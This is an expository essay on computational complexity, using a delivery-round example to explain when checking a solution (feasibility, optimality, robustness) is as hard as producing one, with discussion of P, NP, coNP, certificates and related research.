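# When Checking a Plan or an Optimised Solution Is as Hard as Producing One

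## Background on problems, certificates and complexity classes

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. One of its oldest themes is the difference between finding a solution and checking one. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to fill in but only a minute to check. For a large family of problems called NP, checking a solution is easy by definition. But many planning and optimisation tasks require more than a valid answer, such as the cheapest plan, a plan that works whatever goes wrong, or the plan most likely to succeed. There may be no quick way to check that a plan meets such a requirement.

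### A delivery round

Suppose a van must visit every stop on a list exactly once and return to where it started, and a table gives the distance between every two stops. Finding the shortest such route is called the travelling salesman problem. One particular list with its table is an *instance* of the problem.

With 5 stops there are 12 distinct rounds. From a fixed starting point, the other four stops can follow in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, which counts each round twice, once in each direction. With 20 stops there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ rounds, and a computer that measured a billion a second would need nearly two years to measure them all. With 30 stops, it would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe.

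The dispatcher could pose the problem in three ways. The *decision problem* is the yes/no question of whether a round of at most 100 kilometres exists. The search problem is to produce such a round or report that there is none. The optimisation problem is to produce the shortest round.

If any one of these can be solved quickly, so can the others. Suppose a fast program answers the yes/no question, the distances are whole kilometres, and the shortest round is no longer than 1,000 kilometres. The dispatcher tries a limit of 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and after about ten halvings knows the exact length of the shortest round. To find the round itself, the dispatcher removes one leg at a time, by giving it a very large length in the table, and runs the program again with the limit set to the shortest length. The dispatcher restores the leg only if no round of that length exists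 without it. Twenty stops have 190 possible legs, so after 190 runs only the 20 legs of a shortest round remain.

How hard it is to check a round depends on what is claimed about it. A clerk can check that a round is at most 100 kilometres long by adding up twenty distances. That total isn't enough to check that the round is the shortest possible, because any of the other 6 × 10¹⁶ rounds might be shorter.

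### Polynomial time and reductions

An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes on an input of length n never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. Trying every round fails this test badly. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize, defends the convention with the "feasibility thesis" that a natural problem has a feasible algorithm exactly when it has a polynomial-time one. The thesis is a rule of thumb, and Cook points out that a program needing n¹⁰⁰ steps would never finish even for n = 10. A great advantage of the convention is that it hardly depends on the machine. Moving an algorithm from a more efficient standard model of a computer to the simple Turing machine generally at most squares or cubes the running time, and the square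 or cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial.

The definition concerns the worst case. A problem with no polynomial-time algorithm may still have many instances that good software can solve. In 2006, for example, specialists computed a shortest tour through 85,900 points on a microchip layout.

Theorists compare problems using *reductions*. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. For example, the Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide, given a map of the direct roads between towns, whether a round trip can visit every town exactly once using only those roads. It reduces to the delivery round by assigning distance 1 to each pair of towns with a direct road and distance 2 to every other pair. A round through n towns has n legs, so its length is n if every leg is a direct road and more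 than n otherwise. The map therefore has the required round trip exactly when the new distance table has a round of length at most n.

Any fast program for delivery rounds now gives a fast program for round trips, so if round trips have no fast program, neither do delivery rounds. A problem is *hard* for a class of problems when every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* when it also belongs to the class. For search and optimisation problems, theorists use a looser kind of reduction that may call the program for B many times, as the dispatcher did above. Finding the shortest round is "NP-hard" in this looser sense.

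### P, NP and coNP

The class P consists of the yes/no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. One example is whether a road network has a route of at most 10 kilometres from one given address to another.

The definition of NP is worth having in full. A yes/no problem is in NP if there are a fixed number k and a polynomial-time checking procedure R such that, for every instance x,

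the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ there is a string y, of length at most |x|ᵏ, for which R(x, y) holds.

Here |x| is the length of x. The string y is a *certificate*, and the algorithm that computes R is a *verifier*. For the question "is there a round of at most 100 kilometres?", the certificate is such a round, and the verifier checks that it visits every stop once and that its legs add up to at most 100 kilometres. Every "yes" instance must have at least one short certificate that the verifier accepts, and a "no" instance must have none. The definition does not require a way to find the certificate.

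The class coNP is defined like NP, but with short certificates for the answer "no". For example, if the question is "Is every round longer than 100 kilometres?", a single round of 100 kilometres or less proves that the answer is "no". A list of all the rounds could prove that the answer is "yes", but it would be too long to read, and nobody knows how to write a polynomial-length proof for every instance where the answer is "yes". Most theorists conjecture that this is impossible, or equivalently that NP and coNP differ.

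Some problems belong to both classes. Cook's example is deciding whether a number b has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a. Any such divisor certifies a "yes". The complete list of b's prime factors certifies a "no", because the verifier can check that each factor is prime, that their product is b, and that none is smaller than a.

Factoring also shows that the dispatcher's trick has limits. A polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether a number is composite, but finding its factors appears to be much harder, and a good deal of internet security depends on that difficulty. A yes/no question can therefore be easier than the corresponding search. For NP-complete problems, however, a fast algorithm for either one always gives a fast algorithm for the other.

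An NP-complete problem has to stand in for every problem in NP, so it is not obvious that any exist. Cook found the first in 1971, and Leonid Levin reached a similar result independently. Cook's problem was *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some setting of those variables. The proof starts with the verifier for any problem in NP. The verifier checks an instance and a certificate in a series of small mechanical steps, and a formula can describe those steps, with variables in place of the unknown certificate. Some setting of the variables makes the formula true exactly when some certificate makes the verifier accept. A year later Richard Karp used reductions to show that 20 more natural problems are NP-complete, and the list now runs to thousands, including the yes/no version of the delivery round.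 A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give P = NP. Whether such an algorithm exists was still unknown in December 2026, when the theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), called it the biggest open problem in mathematics.

### Larger classes

The *polynomial hierarchy* extends NP and coNP by alternating "there is" with "for all". Suppose the council may close any ten roads. A question with the form of the class Σ₂P puts "there is" before "for all": is there a round that stays within 100 kilometres, detours included, whichever ten roads close? A question with the form of Π₂P reverses the order: whichever ten roads close, is there a round within 100 kilometres? In this second case, the driver may choose the round after learning which roads are closed. Both classes are on the hierarchy's second level. The magazine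 Nautilus gives a smaller example of a question in the hierarchy: does a network contain a clique of 50 (50 people who all know one another) but no clique of 51? If the clique sizes grow with the network, the first half of the question is an NP claim and the second a coNP claim.

PP is the class of questions about majorities. If each of 100 roads is equally likely to be jammed or clear, there are 2¹⁰⁰ traffic patterns. Whether this round finishes by five o'clock in more than half of them is a PP question. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as finding exactly how many patterns let the round finish by five o'clock.

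PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Games belong to this class, and so does deciding whether a driver who discovers each road closure only on reaching it has a strategy that always gets the van home in time. An algorithm can solve these problems by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory for the next.

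EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to some polynomial in n. Deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n × n board is complete for EXP when the number of moves is unlimited. NEXP is defined like NP, except that certificates can be exponentially long and checking them can take exponential time. EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with exponential memory, with no limit on time.

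With ⊆ for "lies inside", the main line runs:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ polynomial hierarchy ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ EXPSPACE

Like NP, the class coNP contains P and lies inside the polynomial hierarchy. PP contains both NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE. Nobody knows whether PP contains the whole hierarchy, but every problem in the hierarchy can be decided by a polynomial-time algorithm that gets immediate answers to PP questions.

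The inclusion of NP in EXP bears directly on checking and finding. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training language models, makes the general point that any verifier yields a generator, which proposes candidates and tests each in turn. If certificates have m bits, there are 2ᵐ candidates, so this method always works but usually takes exponential time. Finding then differs from checking in the time the search takes.

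Mathematicians have proved that some distant pairs of classes in the chain are different, including P and EXP, and PSPACE and EXPSPACE, but they have not proved this for any two neighbouring classes.

### What the definition of NP leaves open

Solutions to NP problems are easy to check by definition, because NP includes only problems with short, quickly checkable certificates. This gives no reason to expect the same of a problem that nobody has yet shown to be in NP.

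Membership in NP does not guarantee that finding a solution is harder than checking one. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. For NP-complete problems, the belief that finding is harder than checking is the conjecture that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. Writers outside complexity theory sometimes overlook this. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), for example, write in *The Future of Facts* that for many problems generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one, and cite the P versus NP distinction as support.

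In the delivery example, the relation "y is a round for x of at most 100 kilometres" has a polynomial-time verifier, but the relation "y is a shortest round for x" has no obvious one. The two are easily confused when people call route planning "an NP problem" and conclude that its solutions are easy to check. If a dispatcher asks for the shortest round, checking that a round meets the 100-kilometre limit answers a different question.

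The phrase *generation-verification gap* comes from research on language models. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared how well models answer questions, recognise flawed answers and explain the flaws, and wrote of "generator-discriminator-critique gaps". Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, formally defined the "generation-verification gap" as the gain in a model's average score when a verifier's ratings determine the weight of each answer. A model can have this measured gap even on trivia questions, which have no connection to P versus NP. Other papers use the idea from complexity theory. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, appeal to the conjecture that many problems have simpler verifiers than generators, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward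 Model?* (2025) uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem as a test task because it has a gap unless P = NP. In complexity theory, the gap is the difference between the computational resources needed to produce a solution to an instance and those needed to check one.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, but also lists tasks that are no easier to verify than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and testing a new diet takes years, though proposing one takes only a moment. What "checking" means varies between such examples. Once the exact claim to be checked is fixed, complexity theory can treat them in families and ask which claims about a solution have no polynomial-time verifier.

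## What counts as verifying, and when checking is as hard as producing

### Five claims about one round

A dispatcher hands a clerk a 98-kilometre round through the 20 stops and asks whether it is good. The clerk can't start checking until someone defines "good", which has at least five natural meanings.

| Check | Claim about the 98-kilometre round |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | It visits every stop once and returns to the start. |
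| Threshold | It is at most 100 kilometres long. |
| Optimality | No other round is shorter. |
| Near-optimality | It is at most 5% longer than the shortest round. |
| Robustness | Whichever ten roads close, the van gets home within 120 kilometres, detours included. |

The clerk can easily check that a route is feasible by ticking off the stops, and that it meets the threshold by adding up twenty distances. *Syntactic Characterisations of Polynomial-Time Optimisation Classes*, which describes optimisation problems by logical formulas, treats both checks as polynomial-time and places the difficulty in computing the optimal value. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute that value for the problems that correspond to P, but nobody knows how to do so for all those that correspond to NP.

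Whether a solution passes the optimality check depends on the optimal value. *Hardness Amplification of Optimization Problems* (2019) uses a general definition in which a feasible solution to a minimisation problem is optimal if *every* feasible solution of the same instance has an objective value at least as high. Checking optimality is therefore a coNP question, because a single round of 97 kilometres would refute the claim that the 98-kilometre round is the shortest.

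Whether the round is within 5% of the best is also a coNP question, because the claim is false exactly when some round is shorter than 98 ÷ 1.05, or about 93.3 kilometres. But the 5% of slack sometimes lets the clerk confirm the claim with a simple calculation. Any round uses two legs at each stop, so the clerk can add up the two shortest legs at every stop and halve the total, because each leg has two ends. No round can be shorter than the result. If the result is 94 kilometres, the 98-kilometre round is within 5% of the best, though the clerk still doesn't know whether it is the best. With a different distance table, the result might be 70 kilometres, which is too low to show whether the round is within 5%.

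Robustness has nothing to do with other rounds. The clerk has to consider closures instead, and a network of 200 roads has about 2 × 10¹⁶ sets of ten. Suppose the driver keeps to the given order of stops and knows the closures before setting out. If every road on the round has its own bypass, and bypasses never close, the check is easy: the clerk lists the extra distance for each bypass and adds up the ten largest. If the bypasses share roads that can themselves close, one closure can make another much worse, and no such shortcut works in general. The check is then coNP-complete when the number of closures is part of the instance. (With the number fixed at ten, trying every set takes time that grows like the tenth power of the number of roads, which is polynomial and useless.)

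A solution that is hard to check may be even harder to find. Deciding whether a robust round exists has the Σ₂P form, with "there is a round" followed by "whichever roads close". A clerk who already has the round only has to check the second part. DiCicco (2026), in *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions*, studies the same pattern in checking whether a proposed reduction between two problems is correct. In the simplest version, the problems are Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) and the proposed reduction is a program with a time limit. The program is correct if, for every n-bit input, it stops in time with an output of the right length, and the second circuit gives the same answer on that output as the first circuit gives on the input. One bad input refutes the program, and DiCicco proves that the check is coNP-complete. The generation question, whether any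 correct reduction exists, puts "there is" before that "for every". DiCicco shows that both tasks lie higher in the polynomial hierarchy than the problems that the reductions connect.

### Three kinds of verifier

The clerk's work also depends on what information comes with the round. An *unaided verifier* sees only the instance and the solution. A verifier may also receive a certificate, or it may exchange messages with a *prover*, a powerful party it does not trust, and use coin tosses to choose its questions. Such exchanges can establish claims that seem to have no short certificate.

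People often don't distinguish between verifiers that work unaided and verifiers that are given a certificate. A reply to Wentworth's forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) gives two questions that are both called verification. No algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a program computes a given function, but checking whether a purported proof shows that it does is routine and mechanical.

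To state the difference exactly, let x be an instance and s a proposed solution, and let C be the set of all pairs (x, s) for which the claim is true. For the optimality check, C contains (x, s) when s is a shortest round for x. Then *no polynomial-time unaided verifier exists* if no polynomial-time algorithm V satisfies, for every pair,

V accepts (x, s) ⇔ (x, s) is in C.

In other words, C is outside P. With certificates, *no polynomial-time verifier exists* if no polynomial p and polynomial-time algorithm V satisfy, for every pair,

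The pair (x, s) is in C if and only if there is a string w, of length at most p(|x| + |s|), for which V accepts (x, s, w).

In other words, C is outside NP. This is the stronger statement, because P lies inside NP.

Under both definitions, a verifier must be right about every pair. An algorithm that judges 99% of rounds correctly does not qualify, and neither does one that works only on rounds from a particular planner. The definition with certificates requires a certificate for every true claim but no evidence against a false one. For the question "is there a round of at most 100 kilometres?", the round itself was the certificate. The claim that a given round is the shortest already includes the round, so its certificate must be something more. If P ≠ NP, the optimality check for delivery rounds has no polynomial-time unaided verifier. If NP ≠ coNP, it has no polynomial-time verifier with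 certificates either.

Some claims are much easier to check with a certificate. A *linear program* is an optimisation problem with a linear cost and linear constraints, such as choosing how much of each fuel to buy when prices are fixed and the tanks have limited room. It can be solved in polynomial time. In an *interval* linear program, the planner knows only a range for each price or other figure, and a plan is *weakly optimal* if some choice of figures within the ranges makes it the best plan. *Testing weak optimality of a given solution in interval linear programming revisited* (2017) proves that deciding whether a given plan is weakly optimal is NP-hard, so an unaided verifier has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP. Figures within the ranges that make the plan best serve as a certificate, because the verifier can solve one ordinary linear program with them and compare the result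 with the plan.

The same paper shows how much the difficulty depends on the form of the constraints. Its algorithm for the unaided check solves 2ᵏ linear programs, where k is the number of equality constraints. With no equality constraints, the verifier solves one linear program. With ten it must solve 1,024, which is manageable, but with sixty it must solve about 10¹⁸.

Programmers use certificates even where an unaided check would be fast, because a program may have bugs. A *certifying algorithm* outputs a certificate, or "witness", along with its answer, and a separate program, the checker, examines the instance, the answer and the witness together. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates the idea with the greatest common divisor. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides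 both numbers, but that leaves open whether a larger number does too. The extended Euclidean algorithm also outputs two multipliers, in this case 7 and −3, and the checker confirms that

7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21.

Since 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21, any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 also divides 21, so it can't be larger than 21. This one line of arithmetic proves the optimality claim that 21, which divides both numbers, is their greatest common divisor.

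*GraphTrials* (2024), a paper on visual proofs about networks, uses McConnell and colleagues' definition of a certifying algorithm. That definition, unlike the definition of NP, requires a *simple* proof that an answer with a valid witness is correct. *GraphTrials* acknowledges that this wording is vague. The requirement matters in practice because a user who can't tell why the checker should be believed has only moved their trust from one program to another. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* addresses the same concern by formally proving, even for a checker that fits on one page, that it accepts exactly the valid witnesses.

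### What "as hard as" means

Two tasks are *polynomial-time equivalent* if a polynomial-time algorithm for either one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for the other. Checking is *as hard as* producing when they are equivalent in this sense. Theorists prove equivalence by reducing each task to the other, using a looser kind of reduction that may call the other task's program many times.

The dispatcher's halving trick was an argument of this kind. According to *Computational Complexity for Physicists*, it requires the cost of the best solution to be a whole number with at most polynomially many digits. Each halving settles about one binary digit, so a polynomial number of yes/no questions determines the cost.

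A famous result in geometry shows that checking and producing can be equivalent. Suppose the dispatcher may send the van on a different round each day, and a planner proposes how often the van should use each of the 190 legs over the long run, for example one leg on 40% of days and another on 75%. Checking the proposal means deciding whether some mixture of rounds gives these percentages. The achievable lists of percentages form a *polyhedron* Q, a region with flat faces in a space with one dimension for each leg.

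The *separation problem* for Q is to check whether such a list y is in Q and, if it isn't, to find a weight for each leg that gives y a higher weighted total than every point in Q. The *optimisation problem* for Q is to find the point in Q with the highest weighted total for given weights. A polynomial-time algorithm for either problem gives one for the other, by a theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver that *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow* (2017) restates.

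If the weight of each leg is minus its length, the shortest round has the highest total, because a mixture of rounds can't have a lower average length than the shortest round in it. Checking the planner's percentages is therefore as hard as finding the shortest round, even though it looks like the feasibility check that took the clerk a minute for a single round. The theorem also helps with many other polyhedra, since a fast way to check points immediately gives a fast way to find the best one.

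Checking whether a given round is the shortest is as hard as finding the shortest round. A clerk with a fast program for finding shortest rounds can check a 98-kilometre round by running the program and seeing whether its answer is shorter. Less obviously, a fast program that could only check whether a given round was the shortest would lead to a fast program for finding one.

Under this notion of "as hard as", a check that takes n² steps and a search that takes n⁵ count as equally hard, because any two tasks with polynomial-time algorithms are trivially equivalent. A proof of equivalence is therefore informative only when at least one of the tasks has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

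The generation-verification gap can close when checking becomes as hard as producing, as it does when the dispatcher asks whether the round is the shortest possible instead of whether it is within 100 kilometres. It can also close when producing becomes as easy as checking. This is already true for the shortest route between two addresses, and would be true for delivery rounds if P = NP. Checking can even be harder than producing. In Wentworth's post, the task is to produce a program that halts, which is trivial, but no algorithm can tell in general whether a given program halts.

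### When there are few candidates

For some tasks, checking can't be much easier than producing. Suppose an instance of size n has at most p(n) candidate solutions, for some polynomial p, and a fast algorithm can list them. Then anyone with a fast unaided verifier can produce a solution quickly by testing the candidates in turn, which takes at most p(n) checks plus the time to write the list. So if no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a solution, no polynomial-time algorithm can check one unaided. The same holds if the verifier can only tell which of two candidates is better, because the producer can find the best one with p(n) − 1 comparisons, keeping the best so far.

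Choosing a move in a board game is the standard case. A queen on an n × n chessboard has at most 4(n − 1) moves, and no other piece has more when n ≥ 8. There are at most n² pieces, so a player has fewer than 4n³ moves to choose from. If a polynomial-time verifier existed for the claim "this move wins", running it on every move would decide in polynomial time whether the player to move can force a win. But that problem is complete for EXP when the length of the game is unlimited, and P and EXP are provably different. So no unaided polynomial-time verifier for winning moves exists, and this doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture.

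*can we solve chess one day* (2010), a post on a complexity theory blog, illustrates this with an endgame on the ordinary board. White can force checkmate in 99 moves, but only by first moving the king from f2 to g2. The post's two writers found the move in a database of solved endgames and admit that neither of them understands it. White has few legal moves, and the right one takes four characters to write down. But a player who reads it in the database is hardly any closer to confirming it, because that requires finding an answer to every defence Black might try.

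The argument does not apply to complete delivery rounds, because there are far too many of them, but it does apply to partly built ones. If a fast verifier could check whether some shortest round begins with a given sequence of stops, the dispatcher could build a shortest round one stop at a time, testing each possible next stop and keeping one that passes. The van has 19 possible next stops after the first, then 18, and so on, so this would take at most 190 checks. Judging the first few stops of a round is therefore at least as hard as finding a whole shortest round.

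### When the verifier can ignore the proof

A reply to Wentworth's post gives a simple upper bound on how hard checking can be. The bound applies to any yes/no question where the verifier's designer can choose what counts as a proof.

Checking a yes/no claim is never harder than deciding it, provided we can choose the proof format. Suppose an algorithm A decides the claim. We can make the empty string the only proof and have the verifier run A on the instance, accepting if A outputs "yes". This verifier accepts every true claim and no false one. The same argument shows that P is contained in NP, but here A can have any running time.

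None of this helps a clerk who has to judge a solution that someone else chose. Suppose a planner submits a round and claims it is robust. The clerk runs a fast program for finding robust rounds, and it returns a different one. The clerk now knows that a robust round exists, but the planner's round could still fail if the wrong ten roads close. If the clerk instead treats "Is the planner's round robust?" as a separate yes/no question, the bound implies only that checking this claim is no harder than deciding it. That is trivially true, because for an unaided verifier they are the same task, and it leaves open whether checking the planner's round is easier or harder than producing one.

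A program that produces solutions can sometimes be used to check other people's. If the task has only one correct answer, such as the sum of two numbers, the verifier can produce the answer and compare. Another reply to Wentworth makes this point about complete lists. Checking a list of every object with some property can't be harder than producing one, since the checker can make its own list and see whether the two match. The method also works when there are many correct answers, provided that the claim is that a solution is the best and the value of a solution is easy to compute. A program for finding shortest rounds settled whether the 98-kilometre round was optimal in this way. The method doesn't work for a claim that a program halts, because infinitely many programs halt and there is no score on which to compare them.

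A verifier could also refuse to judge arbitrary solutions. One reply to Wentworth proposes sending back any program that doesn't obviously halt and asking for a better one. Such a verifier never accepts a false claim, but it rejects many true ones, so it doesn't meet the definition of an unaided verifier. It may still be good enough for a customer who needs only one working program, as long as the producer can supply one in a form that is easy to check. Wentworth answers that a producer trying to deceive the verifier will look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't.

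## Checking that a solution is the best possible

Checking whether a set of delivery rounds is optimal is a coNP problem, but this doesn't prove that it is hard, because coNP also contains every problem in P. Proving hardness requires a reduction. The simplest one takes a problem that may have no solution and adds a poor solution that is always available.

### The fallback construction

Take any formula φ with true/false variables x₁, …, xₙ, and add one new variable z, which is either 0 or 1. Now consider this optimisation problem:

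minimise z, subject to "φ(x) is true or z = 1".

Setting z = 1 satisfies the constraint whatever the values of x, so there is always a solution with objective value 1. A lower objective value requires setting z = 0 and finding values of x that make φ true. The solution with z = 1 and every x false is therefore optimal exactly when φ has no satisfying assignment.

Satisfiability is NP-complete, so deciding whether a formula has *no* satisfying assignment is coNP-complete. The construction turns that question into an optimality check, and writing the new problem takes little longer than copying φ. The check is therefore coNP-hard, and since it is also in coNP, it is coNP-complete.

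The same holds for 0/1 integer programs, which are linear programs whose variables must each be 0 or 1. If φ is a list of conditions such as "a or not b or c", each condition becomes one linear constraint, in this case

a + (1 − b) + c + z ≥ 1.

Setting z = 1 satisfies every constraint, while setting z = 0 satisfies them all exactly when φ is true. The same construction works for many other tasks, including planning, where the counterpart of z = 1 is a high-cost action that reaches the goal directly.

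For delivery rounds, a real solution that is nearly as good as possible is no easier to judge than the fallback in the formula example. This matters because a sceptic could call that example contrived. The fallback is the same for every formula, so the verifier learns nothing from it, and nobody would submit it as serious work.

### A round that may be one kilometre too long

*On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Papadimitriou and Steiglitz, 1977) proved that deciding whether a given tour can be shortened is NP-complete. Checking that a tour is the shortest possible is the complement of this problem, so it is coNP-complete.

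The proof reuses the reduction from round trips to delivery rounds, where direct roads have length 1 and all other legs have length 2, so a round through n towns has length n only if every leg is a direct road. To get an optimality check, the reduction must also supply a round that is the shortest exactly when no all-direct round trip exists. A round of length n + 1 meets this condition, because only a round of length n is shorter. A longer round may not meet it. If the supplied round has length n + 5, for example, there may be a round of length n + 3 even though the map has no all-direct round trip.

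Such a round uses direct roads for every leg but one. Removing that leg leaves a path that visits every town by direct roads but whose two ends have no road between them. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz therefore needed to show that deciding whether a round trip exists using only direct roads stays hard even when such a path is given, although one would expect the path to help a great deal.

The construction starts with a map of one-way roads and replaces each town with a small network of six junctions. Each network has two entrances, labelled A and B, and two exits, also labelled A and B. The wiring forces any round trip that visits all six junctions to leave by the exit with the same letter as the entrance it used. The original roads run from A exits to A entrances. New roads run from the B exit of each town to the B entrance of the next town on a numbered list, and no road leaves the B exit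 of the last town.

Following the B roads down the list gives a path through every junction. But a round trip can never use them, because once it enters a town by B it has to leave by B, which takes it to the B entrance of the next town, and so on until it is stuck at the end of the list. Every round trip in the new map therefore uses the original roads between towns, so the new map has a round trip exactly when the old map had one. A known construction then converts the one-way roads to two-way roads and preserves the path.

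So checking that a round is the shortest possible is coNP-complete even when every distance is 1 or 2 kilometres and the given round is at most 1 kilometre longer than the shortest. With 1,000 junctions, the clerk is given a round of 1,001 kilometres and has to decide whether one of 1,000 kilometres exists.

Deciding whether a particular leg is absent from every shortest round is NP-hard for the same reason. If the map has no round trip, the given round is a shortest one, and it includes the 2-kilometre leg that closes the path. If the map has a round trip, every shortest round uses only direct roads and so leaves that leg out.

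A solution can have a huge number of rivals and still be easy to check, so the number of rivals alone does not explain the difficulty. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz were studying *local search*, which repeatedly replaces a solution with a better one from a set of "neighbours". Earlier researchers had argued that a local search guaranteed to end at a shortest round must be inefficient because it needs exponentially many neighbours. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz answered with a scheduling problem. Suppose a machine is free for 10 hours. One job takes all 10 hours, 20 other jobs take an hour each, and every job pays its own fee. Someone proposes running the long job. There are 184,756 ways to fill the time with ten short jobs instead, but anyone can check the proposal in a minute by adding up the ten highest fees among the short jobs and comparing the total with the long job's fee. No comparable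 shortcut exists for delivery rounds unless P = NP.

### Using a checker to find the shortest round

Suppose the clerk has a fast program that checks, for any distance table and any round, whether the round is the shortest. The dispatcher wants to know whether a round of at most 100 kilometres exists for the 20 stops. This is an NP question, so Cook's method can turn it into a formula. Further reductions turn the formula into a map, and then into a much larger distance table with a round that may be 1 kilometre longer than the shortest. The dispatcher runs the clerk's program on that table and round. If it finds that the round is not the shortest, a round of at most 100 kilometres exists for the original 20 stops.

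Once the dispatcher can answer such questions, they can find the shortest round by halving and striking out legs as before. A fast way to check optimality therefore gives a fast way to find the optimum, which is the less obvious half of the equivalence between checking and finding. The argument works for any optimisation problem whose optimality check is coNP-complete and whose threshold question is in NP, because a fast checker for such a problem could be used to answer every question in NP quickly.

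This method is indirect because the rounds the program checks are unrelated to the dispatcher's customers. A more direct method keeps the same 20 stops and changes only the distances. *On the relative complexity of 15 problems related to 0/1-integer programming* lists testing optimality and finding an optimum among its equivalent problems, and an elementary argument shows how to get from one to the other.

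The dispatcher starts with any round. If the program says that it isn't the shortest, a shorter one exists, but the dispatcher doesn't yet know which. So the dispatcher goes through the 190 possible legs, each time altering the table so that every round that disagrees with the current one about that leg becomes 100,000 kilometres longer than before, relative to the rest. (If the current round avoids the leg, lengthening the leg does this. If the current round uses the leg, lengthening all the others does.) Then the program checks the current round again:

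- If it still isn't the shortest, some shorter round agrees with it about this leg, and the dispatcher keeps the change.
- If it is now the shortest, every remaining shorter round disagrees with it about this leg, and the dispatcher undoes the change.

After 190 checks, at least one shorter round remains. If a leg's change stayed, the shorter round and the current one must either both use that leg or both skip it. Exactly one of the two rounds must use each of the other legs. Only one set of legs fits these conditions, so the dispatcher can work out the shorter round from the program's yes-or-no answers.

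Repeating this eventually reaches the shortest round, but when the distances have many digits and each step saves only a kilometre, it could take exponentially many steps. Schulz, Weismantel and Ziegler (1995) proved in *0/1–Integer Programming* that a fast way to find any better solution still gives a fast way to find the best one. The standard technique for doing this is *scaling*.

Suppose every distance is a whole number below 1,024, so it can be written with ten binary digits. The dispatcher first keeps only the leading digit of each distance, which makes every distance 0 or 1, and improves a round until it is the shortest. This takes at most 20 improvements because a round has 20 legs. The dispatcher then doubles every distance, which doesn't change which round is shortest, and adds the next digit. Adding the digit lengthens the current round by at most 20 and shortens no round, so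 at most 20 more improvements are needed. All ten digits take at most 200 improvements, and the whole procedure needs fewer than 40,000 checks.

### The certificate lemma

If P ≠ NP, no fast verifier can check optimality for these problems without a certificate. The following lemma limits when certificates can help: if every optimal solution had a certificate of polynomial length that a polynomial-time verifier could check, NP would equal coNP.

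The proof uses the fallback construction. If φ has no satisfying assignment, the fallback is optimal, so by assumption it has a short certificate that the verifier accepts. If φ has a satisfying assignment, the fallback is not optimal, so a verifier that never accepts a false claim rejects every string. An accepted certificate is therefore a short proof that φ has no satisfying assignment, which puts the problem of deciding unsatisfiability in NP. Every problem in coNP reduces to this one, so coNP lies inside NP. Exchanging "yes" and "no" shows that NP also lies inside coNP.

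The converse also holds, because optimality checking is in coNP, and if coNP equalled NP, every optimal solution would have a short certificate. The lemma's assumption that NP ≠ coNP therefore cannot be weakened, and it is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Li and Hai (2026), in *CASP*, prove a version with a weaker assumption, that each instance has at least *some* optimal solution with a certificate. To show that every solution costs at least k, one could then present that optimal solution with its certificate. The verifier would check the certificate and confirm that the solution costs at least k. For problems such as set cover and facility location, where deciding whether every solution costs at least k is coNP-complete, this again puts coNP inside NP.

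They study *learning-augmented* algorithms, which use machine-learned predictions to speed up a search, and point out that even a perfect prediction of the optimum does not remove the barrier. In the proof, the verifier already had S but lacked evidence that no better solution exists. A user with a perfect predictor would always have the best solution but, unless NP = coNP, would have no general way to prove to anyone else that it is the best.

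Each premise of the lemma matters, and dropping one can make certificates possible.

The lemma applies only when checking optimality is coNP-hard. As far as anyone knows, this is not the case for shortest routes or linear programs. A verifier can check a route between two addresses by finding the shortest one itself. Every optimal solution of a linear program has a short certificate, which comes from a second linear program called its dual.

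The certificate must also be short. A list of all the rounds would prove optimality, but it is exponentially long. Optimisation software produces more compact proofs, which are sometimes manageable and sometimes enormous. The verifier must be fast, since one with unlimited time needs no certificate, and it must never accept a false claim. The lemma does not apply to verifiers that can question a prover and tolerate a tiny chance of error.

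Finally, the lemma concerns certificates for *every* instance, but Li and Hai give a class of instances of the vertex cover problem that do have them. An example of the problem is a city choosing the cheapest set of junctions for cameras so that every road has a camera on at least one end. If the city could install fractions of a camera, this would be a linear program, which always has a best solution in which each junction gets 0, ½ or 1 camera. Nemhauser and Trotter proved that some cheapest set of whole cameras includes all the junctions with value 1 and none with value 0, so only the junctions with value ½ remain to be settled.

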